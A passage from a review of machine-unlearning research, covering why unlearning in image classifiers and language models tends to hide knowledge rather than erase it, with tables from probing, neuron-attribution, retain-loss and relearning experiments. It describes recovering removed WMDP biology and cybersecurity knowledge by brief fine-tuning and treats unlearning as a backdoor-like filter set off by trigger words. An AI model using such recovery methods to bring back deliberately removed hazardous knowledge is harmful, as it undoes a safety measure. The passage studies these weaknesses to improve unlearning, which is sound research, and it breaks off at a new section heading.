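Habbati and colleagues found that unlearning can suppress a class without changing the late weights. They froze the last block and the output layer, which hold three quarters of the weights, and trained the rest to assign random wrong labels to the forgotten class. Accuracy on that class still fell to between 0% and 4%.

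They then looked for the class in the network's features in two ways. They trained a linear probe on many labelled images to separate the class from the others. In a simpler test, they averaged the features of five images of the class and checked whether further images lay close to that average. The first row of the table shows SalUn, a method that updates the half of the weights with the largest forget gradients, wherever they are in the network.

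| | CIFAR-10 probe | CIFAR-10 five images | CIFAR-100 probe | CIFAR-100 five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late weights could change | 98.0% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 25.5% |
| Only early weights could change | 96.8% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 59.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 91.8% | 41.5% | 87.4% | 25.5% |

Moving the edit to earlier layers did not erase the class. The probe detected it about equally well in both cases, and about five percentage points better than in a retrained network. A high probe score alone does not show that a network has retained a class, since the retrained network could recognise most images of a class it had never been trained on from general visual features. The five-image test on CIFAR-100 can instead understate what remains. SalUn matched retraining exactly on that test, although the probe could still detect a difference.

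It hardly mattered which weights SalUn selected. Selecting a random half of the weights gave 93.9% on the CIFAR-10 five-image test, compared with 93.2% for SalUn's selection. The weights SalUn selected for one class also overlapped about as much with those selected for another class as with those selected using the retain set. Gradient size therefore did not identify weights specific to the forgotten class.

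### Editing earlier layers of a language model

There is no simple rule about depth in language models either. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared layers while unlearning WMDP from the 32-layer Zephyr-7B. It first used causal tracing to look for stored knowledge, which involves adding noise to a prompt so that the model fails, restoring one component's clean activation, and measuring how much of the right answer's probability returns. MLPs had the most influence in roughly layers 3 to 9, and attention in layers 14 to 20.

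The individual MLP scores were highest in layers 3 to 6, but editing those layers badly damaged the model's general abilities and failed to remove the hazardous knowledge. Fang and colleagues suspect that the first layers handle generic features that every task needs. Edits to layers 12 to 15 and 21 to 24 also failed to remove the knowledge. Editing layers 6 to 9 gave the best results, with accuracy on the biology questions falling from 63.8% to 29.9% while the MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

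When Fang and colleagues also updated part of the attention in layers 6 to 9, the model forgot less and lost more general ability, with accuracy of 41.4% on biology and 33.1% on MMLU. They argue that attention gathers context for all kinds of text, so training can lower the forget loss by garbling the context without changing the stored associations.

These results may not apply to GA or NPO, because the loss in *KUDA* turns the model's activations on forget-set text away from their original direction. *KUDA* also judged whether knowledge was removed by the drop in test accuracy, which suppression can cause too. The edited models resisted prompts that stressed important keywords, and rounding their weights to 4 bits did not bring the knowledge back. Neither test trains the model further, so they don't show whether the best layers to edit are also the best for erasure.

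### Neurons that oppose the answer

A comparison of whole layers cannot show whether neurons have stopped supporting an answer or others have started to oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to tell these apart. By a neuron they mean a single number in the vectors that the attention and MLP parts compute. They defined the influence of neuron $i$ at token $k$ on the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

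$$A_{i,k} = h_{i,k} \times \frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

where $h_{i,k}$ is the neuron's activation. The derivative is the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation, so the product estimates how much probability the neuron adds compared with being switched off. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.1 has an influence of 0.2. If the derivative is −0.1, the influence is −0.2 and the neuron works against the answer.

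For every neuron, they then compared its strongest support and its strongest opposition before and after unlearning, averaged over the $n$ examples in the forget set:

$$D_i^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum\Big[\max_k A_{i,k}^{\text{before}} - \max\big(\max_k A_{i,k}^{\text{after}},\, 0\big)\Big]$$

$$D_i^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum\Big[\min_k A_{i,k}^{\text{before}} - \min_k A_{i,k}^{\text{after}}\Big]$$

$D_i^+$ is lost support and $D_i^-$ is added opposition, and a negative value of either counts as zero. Because of the extra zero in the first formula, when a neuron switches from support to opposition, only its fall to zero counts as erasure. If one neuron's influence falls from 0.20 to 0.18 and another's from −0.01 to −0.30, the first loses 0.02 of support and the second adds 0.29 of opposition. The second neuron accounts for most of the change, and the first still supports the answer almost as strongly as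 before.

Yang and colleagues applied these measures to Llama 3.2 3B after it had unlearned facts about celebrities from the FaithUn dataset. They ranked the neurons by each measure and added up the largest values. For most unlearning methods, added opposition was much larger than lost support. They call the opposing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons" and conclude that these suppress the knowledge while the neurons that encode it stay largely intact.

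Under GradDiff, support fell mainly in the last layers. The opposition arose mostly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found, with a different method, that unlearning disrupts a model's focus on the keywords that support the right answer. These attention findings are compatible with the large role of MLP coefficients in Hong and colleagues' experiments, because a change in attention also changes the MLP coefficients computed after it.

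The comparison of support and opposition has a weakness, however, because a neuron's influence on a probability depends on how confident the model is. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the derivative of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the derivative of the lead in logits. That factor is about 0.0067 when the model gives its answer a probability of 99.3%, and 0.25 when it is at chance. Lowering the probability from 99.3% to 50% therefore makes every neuron's influence about 38 times larger, even if its effect on the logits is unchanged. The measure would count the growth in negative influence as added opposition, but would record no lost support because positive influence would have grown too. Positive influence did increase under GradDiff, which surprised Yang and colleagues. How much of the result this explains depends on how confident the original model was in its answers.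 Measuring influence on the logits instead would remove the problem.

In another test, which does not use these influence scores, they applied the model's output layer to its intermediate activations and checked whether the right answer scored higher than a random wrong one. In a model without the knowledge, it should score higher about half the time. After GradDiff, it did so only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. Errors this consistent reveal the right answer, as in the earlier example with "1948" and "1949".

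### Preventing the opposition

If opposing neurons hide the knowledge, preventing them from forming should force training to remove the support instead. Yang and colleagues' method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to GradDiff:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSIUU}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I^-}\ \sum_{(x,y)} \big(A_i^{\,t-1} - A_i^{\,t}\big)^2$$

$I^-$ is the set of units whose influence on the forget-set answers is negative at training step $t$. The penalty discourages that influence from changing between steps. To save computation, the method treats individual weights as the units and multiplies each weight by its gradient. With SSIUU, support declined across a broad range of layers, and in the test on intermediate activations the right answer scored highest about half the time.

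To test whether the knowledge was gone, Yang and colleagues trained the unlearned models on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested them on the rest. In a separate test they trained on 1,000 unrelated examples of instructions and responses. The questions had three options, and the researchers kept only those that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every method started at 0%. These are the highest accuracies that Llama 3.2 3B reached, averaged over three runs:

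| | After 10% of the forget set | After 30% of the forget set | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| GradDiff | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 46.7% | 15.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

SSIUU has the lowest score in every column and beats GradDiff, the method it builds on, by a wide margin. After training on 10% of the forget set, it beats NPO by only 3.5 percentage points, which is probably about one question. The forget set contained about 33 questions, and fewer remained for the test: GA's score of 68.42% equals 13 out of 19, and SSIUU's 14.81% equals 4 out of 27. GA and NPO differ by 50 points, or roughly ten questions. On this test, using NPO instead of GA made far more difference than adding SSIUU's penalty to NPO would have.

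The penalty looks more useful on a second model, Qwen 2.5 3B. After training on 10% of the forget set, SSIUU scored 4.8% and NPO 23.3%, and after 30% they scored 29.4% and 47.9%. The same comparison wasn't possible on TOFU because the NPO model collapsed.

Low scores on these tests are also hard to interpret. A model that knows nothing would stay at 0% if further training left its wrong guesses unchanged, and would score about 33% if training reshuffled them at random. The facts came from pretraining, so there was no oracle model to show where in that range such a model would fall. GA's 68.4% is well above the range, which indicates surviving knowledge. NPO and SSIUU both fall within the range on Llama, as does every method after unrelated training, to within a fraction of a point.

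NPO did well on celebrities, but in *PrivUn*, fine-tuning recovered about as many private details after NPO as after GA. The two studies used different facts, different kinds of questions and different amounts of further training, and Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning as soon as accuracy reached chance. NPO may hide less knowledge than GA under some of these conditions, but the two losses alone do not determine the difference.

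## How the retain loss favours blocking a topic

A retain loss limits the damage that unlearning does to a model's other knowledge, but it may also steer training towards suppression. Forgotten and retained knowledge often rely on the same internal features. Deleting a shared feature makes the model worse on retained text, which raises the retain loss. A block that acts only when the forgotten topic comes up barely raises the retain loss, because it doesn't affect how the model handles retained text.

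Suppose two changes to the weights lower the forget loss equally. One deletes a shared feature and raises the retain loss by 0.2, while the other blocks the topic and raises it by 0.001. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the retain loss, blocking gives a total loss that is lower by $0.199\lambda$. This advantage shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ does, so if the argument is right, unlearning with a weaker retain loss should erase more.

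### What it costs to delete a shared feature

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the premise that forgetting a topic damages other knowledge more when the two share representations. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles, but varied how much biology shared with other subjects. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. During some training steps, biology articles could update only this reserved part, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with it switched off. The share of these steps varied between models, from zero to 100%. Models trained with a larger share represented biology and other subjects more separately.

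The researchers then made each model unlearn biology and compared how much the retain loss had risen by the time the forget loss had risen by 0.4. Under RMU and weighted gradient ascent, the retain loss rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. Under a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on the retain set, it rose only about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may also have changed other properties of the models. They measured only losses, so the experiment shows that forgetting raises the retain loss more when knowledge is more entangled, but not that training hides knowledge as a result.

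The argument also requires suppression to be cheap. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, showed that it can be much cheaper than ordinary unlearning makes it. They took the change $\Delta$ that unlearning had made to a weight matrix, collected the matrix's input activations $X$ on a small sample of retained text, and replaced $\Delta$ with the matrix $T$ that minimises

$$\|T - \Delta\|^2 + \gamma\,\|XT\|^2$$

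The first term keeps $T$ close to the original change, and the second, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises $T$'s effect on retained text. The solution shrinks $\Delta$ most along the directions that retained text uses most. The researchers then scaled up the remaining change to restore the forgetting.

They applied this to a Llama 3.2 3B model that had unlearned 10% of TOFU with NPO. Extraction strength, which measures how readily the model completes the original answers, rose from 0.132 to 0.521 on the retain set and stayed at 0.060 on the forget set. Much of the damage to retained answers was therefore unnecessary for suppressing the forgotten ones. But extraction strength measures only outputs, so the forgotten answers could still have been in the weights.

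### Hiding a feature in a small network

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, worked through the choice between deleting and hiding in a network small enough to trace every contribution. It is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input $x$ gives the strengths of 16 features, each present 10% of the time, and the network compresses them into four numbers:

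$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Sixteen features cannot all have separate directions in four dimensions, so some must overlap. The researchers gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. Together, A and B contribute $e_B(x_B - x_A)$ to $h$, where $e_B$ is B's column of $E$.

They then tried to stop 30 such networks from reporting B without harming A. They measured detection of B by AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher score than a random input without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

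| | Detection of B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.853 | 0.020 |
| B's direction removed from $h$ | 0.499 | 0.046 |
| B's output trained towards zero | 0.504 | 0.020 |

Removing B's direction also removes A, because both lie on the same line. If the two directions overlap only partly, a linear map can delete one and preserve the other exactly, but it must amplify some inputs by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The factor is about 2.3 when $\rho = 0.9$ and about 7 when $\rho = 0.99$.

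Because the researchers had frozen $E$, training B's output towards zero could change only B's row of $U$ and B's bias. This guaranteed that the error on A would stay the same. It was still unclear whether a usable signal remained behind B's suppressed output.

The output for B is $\text{ReLU}(s + b_B)$, where $s$ is a score computed from $h$ and $b_B$ is a bias. In all 100 networks of a larger set, the score still rose when B was present, but training had pushed $s + b_B$ below zero, where ReLU returns zero. Restoring only the bias to its earlier value raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

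Recovery was incomplete, but detection was also incomplete before suppression. A at strength 0.3 and A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3 contribute the same amount along the shared direction, so no output layer could always tell the two inputs apart.

The training loss did not even require B's output to be uninformative. When B has strength $t$ and its output is $y$, the relevant part of the loss is

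$$\frac{(y - t)^2}{16} + y^2$$

which is lowest at $y = t/17$. With $E$ frozen, dividing the best possible reconstruction of B by 17 therefore minimises the loss. The output becomes much quieter but ranks inputs exactly as before.

### When training the other outputs weakens the feature

When Samanta and colleagues let $E$ change at the same rate as $U$, the length of $e_B$ fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped (AUROC 0.501).

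To find the cause, they took the networks whose B output they had already silenced, unfroze $E$, and trained them for another 5,000 steps in three ways. They then looked for B in $h$ with a linear probe and a probe built from decision trees, which can detect more complicated patterns.

| Further training | Length of $e_B$ | Linear probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
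| The other 15 outputs, B sometimes present | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The other 15 outputs, B never present | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs almost eliminated B's contribution, even though there was no loss on B's own output. This is the opposite of what the retain-loss argument would suggest. B occurs independently of the other features, so it cannot help to reconstruct them and only gets in the way. If $v$ is B's contribution to $h$ and the rest of the network stays fixed, the loss on the other outputs is

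$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,v^\top H v$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of B's strength, $n$ is 16, and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction in $h$. Gradient descent shrinks $v$ along every direction that affects those outputs and leaves it unchanged along directions that do not.

Whether retained training preserves or weakens a hidden feature therefore depends on whether the representation can change and whether the feature disturbs retained outputs during training. In unlearning, at least some of the layers that form representations can usually change. But a retain set normally leaves out the forgotten topic, much like the run in which B was never present. In that run, $e_B$ received no gradient and kept its exact length. A retain set that mentions the topic in passing might create some pressure to remove the topic's features, though language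 features are rarely independent, and a retain loss can also reward keeping part of a feature that helps predict other things.

Even the weakened feature was not completely gone, since the tree probe still scored 0.718. Adding a little noise reduced that score to about chance. Samanta and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that unlearning in large language models follows the same dynamics.

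### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

If one block hides many facts in a language model, removing it for some of them should reveal the others. Researchers can test for a block this way, since they cannot simply look for a missing bias. Deeb and Roger did so mainly on Llama 3 8B, using facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed.

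They divided each set of facts into five parts of 157 questions. Four parts formed a group called T and the fifth a group called V. The model first unlearned all five parts from plain-text statements, by GradDiff, RMU or training on random wrong answers. The researchers chose settings at which accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. They then retrained the model on T, in multiple-choice format, and tested it on V. Their recovery rate is

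$$\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with the question format cannot inflate the rate. It exceeded 88% for every method.

Learning when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain does not teach a model when Pac-Man came out, so retraining on T must have changed something that was also suppressing the answers in V. A single block on the whole topic would explain this well. But unlearning could instead have created a small block for each fact. If those blocks were in overlapping weights, removing some of them would also have disturbed the rest.

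Another of Deeb and Roger's experiments comes close to testing this. They taught a model randomly generated birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied GradDiff to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. The retain set was other people's randomly generated birthdays. Blocking all birthdays would have ruined the model's performance on the retain set, so it had to learn whose birthdays to block.

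After unlearning, the model had 35% accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten and 82% on those to be retained. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten to 83%. Untouched facts can therefore recover even when the model hides facts person by person, so their recovery doesn't prove that a single block covers the topic. It does show that the blocks are not independent of one another. Palit and colleagues found that fine-tuning on many facts produces a large shared shift, which suggests one way the blocks could be linked.

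The birthdays were also the main exception to their results. When the model learned them through ordinary fine-tuning, with no frozen layers, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after GradDiff and after training on wrong answers. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a model that had never seen the birthdays would score about the same. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach the facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

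### Filters and triggers

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) describe the block as a filter that stops a model from answering questions on a topic. They tested RMU and a form of gradient ascent whose retain loss keeps the output distribution close to the original model's. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the models for 1,000 steps on general web text. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, with missing answers counted as wrong. The second column includes only the questions the model answered.

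| | All questions | Answered questions | All questions after web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 66.3% | 66.5% | – |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | 18.5% | 68.9% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6% | 39.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 71.0% | 71.0% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 3.0% | 59.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 10.8% | 29.6% | 72.0% |

Training on web text restored almost all the lost accuracy, and in similar tests on a broader biology dataset, 100 steps were usually enough. General web text may contain some biology, but it could hardly teach a model so many specialised facts so quickly.

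The second column is weaker evidence. After gradient ascent, Llama answered only about 5% of the questions, and these could be the ones the filter missed. We can infer little about the other 95% from its accuracy on these.

That column helps show whether the block is ordinary refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. A model that knows an answer but declines to give it should do well whenever it does answer. The models unlearned with gradient ascent fit this pattern, but the RMU models scored much closer to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU seems to disrupt recall itself, at least until further training repairs it.

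Gradient ascent and NPO use no examples of refusals, and the unlearned models often produce nonsense where a chatbot would politely decline. DPO towards "I do not know the answer", by contrast, trains refusal directly. Like refusal, the filter depends on the topic, but with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU it may use a different mechanism.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares the block to a backdoor, a rule planted during training that makes a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. In unlearning, words from the forget set become the triggers. The retain loss is a partial defence because it trains the model to behave normally on other text.

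They tested this on Zephyr-7B models that had unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. They replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% for RMU and similar methods and 43.3% for preference-based methods. With NPO and a retain loss on the output distribution, it fell by 50.9%.

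A single irrelevant word was enough to disrupt answers that the models should have retained. Such a crude trigger probably survives unlearning because the retain set rarely includes "SARS-CoV-2" in an unrelated question, so the retain loss hardly penalises it. The researchers reduced the problem by adding random noise to the original model's activations on retained text, which serve as targets for the retain loss. This restored about two thirds of the lost accuracy for RMU and similar methods and about half for preference-based methods. They say the noise makes the trigger less sharp without erasing the knowledge. The evidence that the knowledge survives comes from retraining, not from the trigger test, since a model that had lost the knowledge could be disrupted just as easily.

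### A damaged feature instead of a block

Training on general web text can bring unlearned knowledge back, which suggests that unlearning does not add a perfectly selective filter. If a filter had no effect on ordinary text, training on that text would be unlikely to remove it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) explains this for a single linear layer. The gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ has the input activation $x_j$ as a factor, so the weight does not change if that input is zero throughout the training text. Changes confined to such weights should survive training on retained text. If that training brings the knowledge back, unlearning must have changed weights that also have nonzero inputs on ordinary text.

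In Doshi and Stickland's experiments, unlearning biology with gradient ascent raised Zephyr-7B's perplexity on web text from 7.9 to about two billion, despite the retain loss. RMU raised it only to 10.3, yet training on web text still restored most of that model's biology knowledge.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, therefore propose instead that unlearning damages general features that the forgotten facts depend on, and that further training repairs those features because the model also needs them to predict other text. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely as the capital of France by making the model forget the fact or forget what "capital" means. By their measure, which compares the weight updates for the two facts, unlearning the capital of France suppresses "Madrid" as the capital of Spain 84%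 as strongly as it suppresses "Paris" as the capital of France.

In one experiment, researchers ran unlearning on WMDP questions 50 times and then retrained each model on different facts from the same category, following Deeb and Roger. Retraining could undo the forgetting that occurred after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, but not the forgetting before that point. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, as the highest at which this pattern held, so the exact figure may not carry over to other models. When they stopped existing methods at the same limit, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. *RepSelect* (2026) likewise reports that only its own method meaningfully unlearned WMDP's biology material within a fixed limit on damage to the retain set.

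On this account the knowledge is also suppressed, because the fact remains in the weights but something needed to recall it is broken. According to the original argument, protecting retained text favours suppressing facts. But Sondej and Yang found that keeping the damage to retained text extremely small made forgetting harder to reverse.

They advise avoiding the damage in the first place, because repairing it by training on a retain set is slow and costly. One of their experiments used Circuit Breakers, a method that makes a model's activations on harmful text differ from the original ones. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell, then abruptly rose again during unlearning as the retain loss undid the forgetting. The retain loss seems to have acted much like the later fine-tuning that revives knowledge in other models.

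### Changing the weight of the retain loss

If the retain loss were the main reason for suppression, lowering its weight should erase more knowledge. Deeb and Roger varied the weight between zero and 1,000 while using RMU to unlearn the years of historical events. Even when the weight was so low that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining on T still restored high accuracy on V. In other runs across their methods and datasets, retraining often recovered the facts after unlearning with no retain loss at all. They conclude that the need to preserve other abilities is not what stops these methods from removing information.

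Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also compared GA, which has no retain loss, with GradDiff, which has one, on TOFU. They fine-tuned each unlearned Llama 3.2 1B model for one epoch, either on the retain set alone or on the retain and forget sets together. The table shows extraction strength on the forget set, averaged over three forget-set sizes. In tests by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, a model of this size scored about 0.73 before unlearning.

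| | Usefulness after unlearning | Extraction strength after unlearning | After training on the retain set | After training on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| GA | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| GradDiff | 0.498 | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |

Training on the retain set did not help the retrained model produce the forgotten answers, so the retain set cannot have taught them. The same training more than tripled the GA model's score, which means that many of the answers had survived unlearning even though GA used no retain loss to preserve them.

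GA also did much more general damage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the retain loss. Some of GA's larger gain may come from repairing that damage, which lets the model express facts it still has. A better test would compare models with equal forgetting and usefulness, but matching them is difficult when the retain loss strongly affects both.

More thorough removal does seem to harm retained knowledge. When Yang and colleagues strengthened their penalty on the growth of opposing neurons, the forgotten facts became harder to recover, but accuracy on unseen retained questions began to fall. A retain loss could therefore discourage thorough removal. It cannot be the main cause of suppression, however, because knowledge also survives when the retain loss has zero weight. Its clearer effect is to limit how widely the suppression spreads. GA alone disrupts almost everything the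 model does, including its answers on the forgotten topic, and a retain loss confines more of that disruption to the topic.

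## Why forget sets reach only some ways of recalling a fact

The causes so far concern knowledge that unlearning targets but fails to remove. Other knowledge may survive because the forget set doesn't cover it. If a fact appears many times in pretraining, the model can often recall it through several retrieval routes, including different wordings, languages and question formats, reversed questions, and inference from other facts. The forget loss is computed only on the forget set's prompts, so it changes other routes only as far as they share features or weights with those prompts.

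In the simplified case that Dolgova and colleagues analysed, the size of this effect depends on how much the prompts' features overlap. Suppose a model is asked in English when the World Health Organization was founded, and unlearning lowers the lead of "1948" by 10, from 5 to −5. If the overlap with the French version is 0.2, on a scale where identical features score 1, the lead in French falls by only 2, from 5 to 3. If there are only two possible answers, the model then gives the right one a probability of 0.7% in English and 95% in French.

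### One stored fact or several

Missing some ways of recalling a fact matters less if every way relies on the same stored copy, because erasing that copy would block them all. If the model stores separate copies, each would have to be erased.

Some evidence suggests that models store separate copies of a fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes distinct sets of neurons that hold the same fact, and the model's prediction suffers badly only when both sets are suppressed. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) showed that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Some training methods overcome this, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that the resulting models' representations of the two directions are still far apart, apparently as separate entries.

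*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues instead that models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, but across 13 models, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. This does not rule out separate copies, because a model that sees the options could check each one in the direction it learned.

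Suppose a model holds four separate copies of the WHO's founding year. It uses one when asked for the year in English, one when asked in French, one to name the UN agency founded in 1948, and one to work out how many years younger the WHO is than the United Nations. The forget set contains only the English question. The table shows the results different tests would give.

| Test | English copy erased, others untouched | English copy blocked, others untouched | All four blocked | All four erased |
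|---|---|---|---|---|
| English question | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The other three questions | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Probe during the English question | Finds nothing | Finds the year | Finds the year | Finds nothing |
| Relearning on other facts, then the English question | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |

Asking only the English question does not distinguish these four models. New questions reveal, without further training, the copies of the fact that training never touched. Probes and relearning tests reveal copies that training has blocked, but they can miss an untouched copy if they use only the English question. Routes in real models share many layers, so real results will be less clear-cut.

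Missed routes cannot explain all the recovery in earlier experiments. Deeb and Roger's models became much worse at the multiple-choice questions after unlearning, then could answer them again after retraining on other facts. If unlearning had missed the route the models used to answer these questions, they would have kept answering them throughout.

### Changing the question

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured how well forgetting carries over from one question format to another. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn facts about 200 famous people. GA and NPO trained on plain text about these people, while DPO and ordinary training to refuse used question-answer pairs. The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of the right answer relative to the original model.

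| | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer spelled out letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Training towards refusals | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

The methods that trained on questions worked best on direct questions and hardly at all on multiple choice. GA and NPO did well when the answer used the same tokens as the forget set, but much worse when the model could answer with a letter such as "A", whose probability the forget loss had never lowered.

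Part of this gap comes from guessing. If there were four options, a model without the knowledge would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%, so the largest possible reduction from the original 71.5% would be 65%. GA lowered the probability to 57.2%, less than a third of the way to chance. Some of the apparent forgetting was also general damage, since GA reduced the probability of retained answers by 21% in the fill-in-the-blank format.

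Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, ran a more direct test of missed routes. They took claims from papers in the pretraining data of OLMo, an open language model, and wrote two separate sets of questions about the same claims. They then unlearned one set and tested the model on both. These are the shares of exactly correct answers for the computer science papers, when training could update all the weights:

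| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| GradDiff on the first set | 55.6% | 87.1% |
| GradDiff on the second set | 92.4% | 53.9% |
| NPO with a retain loss on the first set | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| NPO with a retain loss on the second set | 92.5% | 77.8% |

Almost none of the forgetting carried over. The true-or-false questions suggest a possible reason. In a separate breakdown of the computer science results, after GradDiff was applied to the first set, the model got 68 of that set's 101 true-or-false questions wrong, but none of the 101 in the other set. Guessing would give about half wrong in each. The model may have learned to answer "false", which would cause few errors on the second set if most of its statements were false. The published examples fit this explanation, because all of them are true statements that the unlearned models labeled false.

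Forgetting did spread in some runs on Llama 3 8B. After NPO with a retain loss on the first set of medical questions, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on that set and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the other. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 64.8% to 47.3%, so the spread may reflect wider damage to the model rather than removal of the claims.

### How the model first learned the fact

The number of ways a model can recall a fact should depend on its training data. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this by teaching Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B the same invented facts in different ways. They used two datasets. Eval-DU+ contains 862 facts about 100 fictitious people and their families, and TOFU+ adds new wordings to TOFU.

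They measured how selectively each model forgot. At several points during unlearning, they recorded what share of its original score the model kept on the targeted facts and on the retained facts. The final score is the area under the curve that plots the retained-fact share against the targeted-fact share. A score of 1 means the model lost the targeted facts without losing any others, and 0.5 means it lost both at the same rate. The test sentences appeared in neither the original training nor the unlearning, so a model scored well only if its forgetting carried over to new wordings. The results below are for GA with one wording of each fact in the forget set.

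| How the model learned the facts | Llama, Eval-DU+ | Gemma, Eval-DU+ | Llama, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three wordings of the targeted facts only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings of the retained facts only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Three wordings of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Passages that mix many facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| The same passages, with whole passages to forget | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
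| Passages with one fact per sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 | – |

Targeted facts were harder to remove selectively when the model had learned them in three wordings, as expected if it can recall a fact by multiple routes. But three wordings also meant three times as many training examples per fact, so stronger memorisation could also explain the result.

Unlearning was slightly more selective when every fact had three wordings than when it had one. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organised way, which makes them easier to target. If so, extra wordings may sometimes lead to a single copy that one forget-set example can reach, instead of several separate copies.

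Mixed passages had the largest effect. On Eval-DU+, when GA targeted a single fact in a mixed passage, it damaged that fact no more than the rest. Giving each fact its own sentence restored most of GA's selectivity. Much pretraining text resembles the mixed passages, but these experiments used only facts added by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found can respond to unlearning differently from facts learned in pretraining.

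### Forgetting in another language

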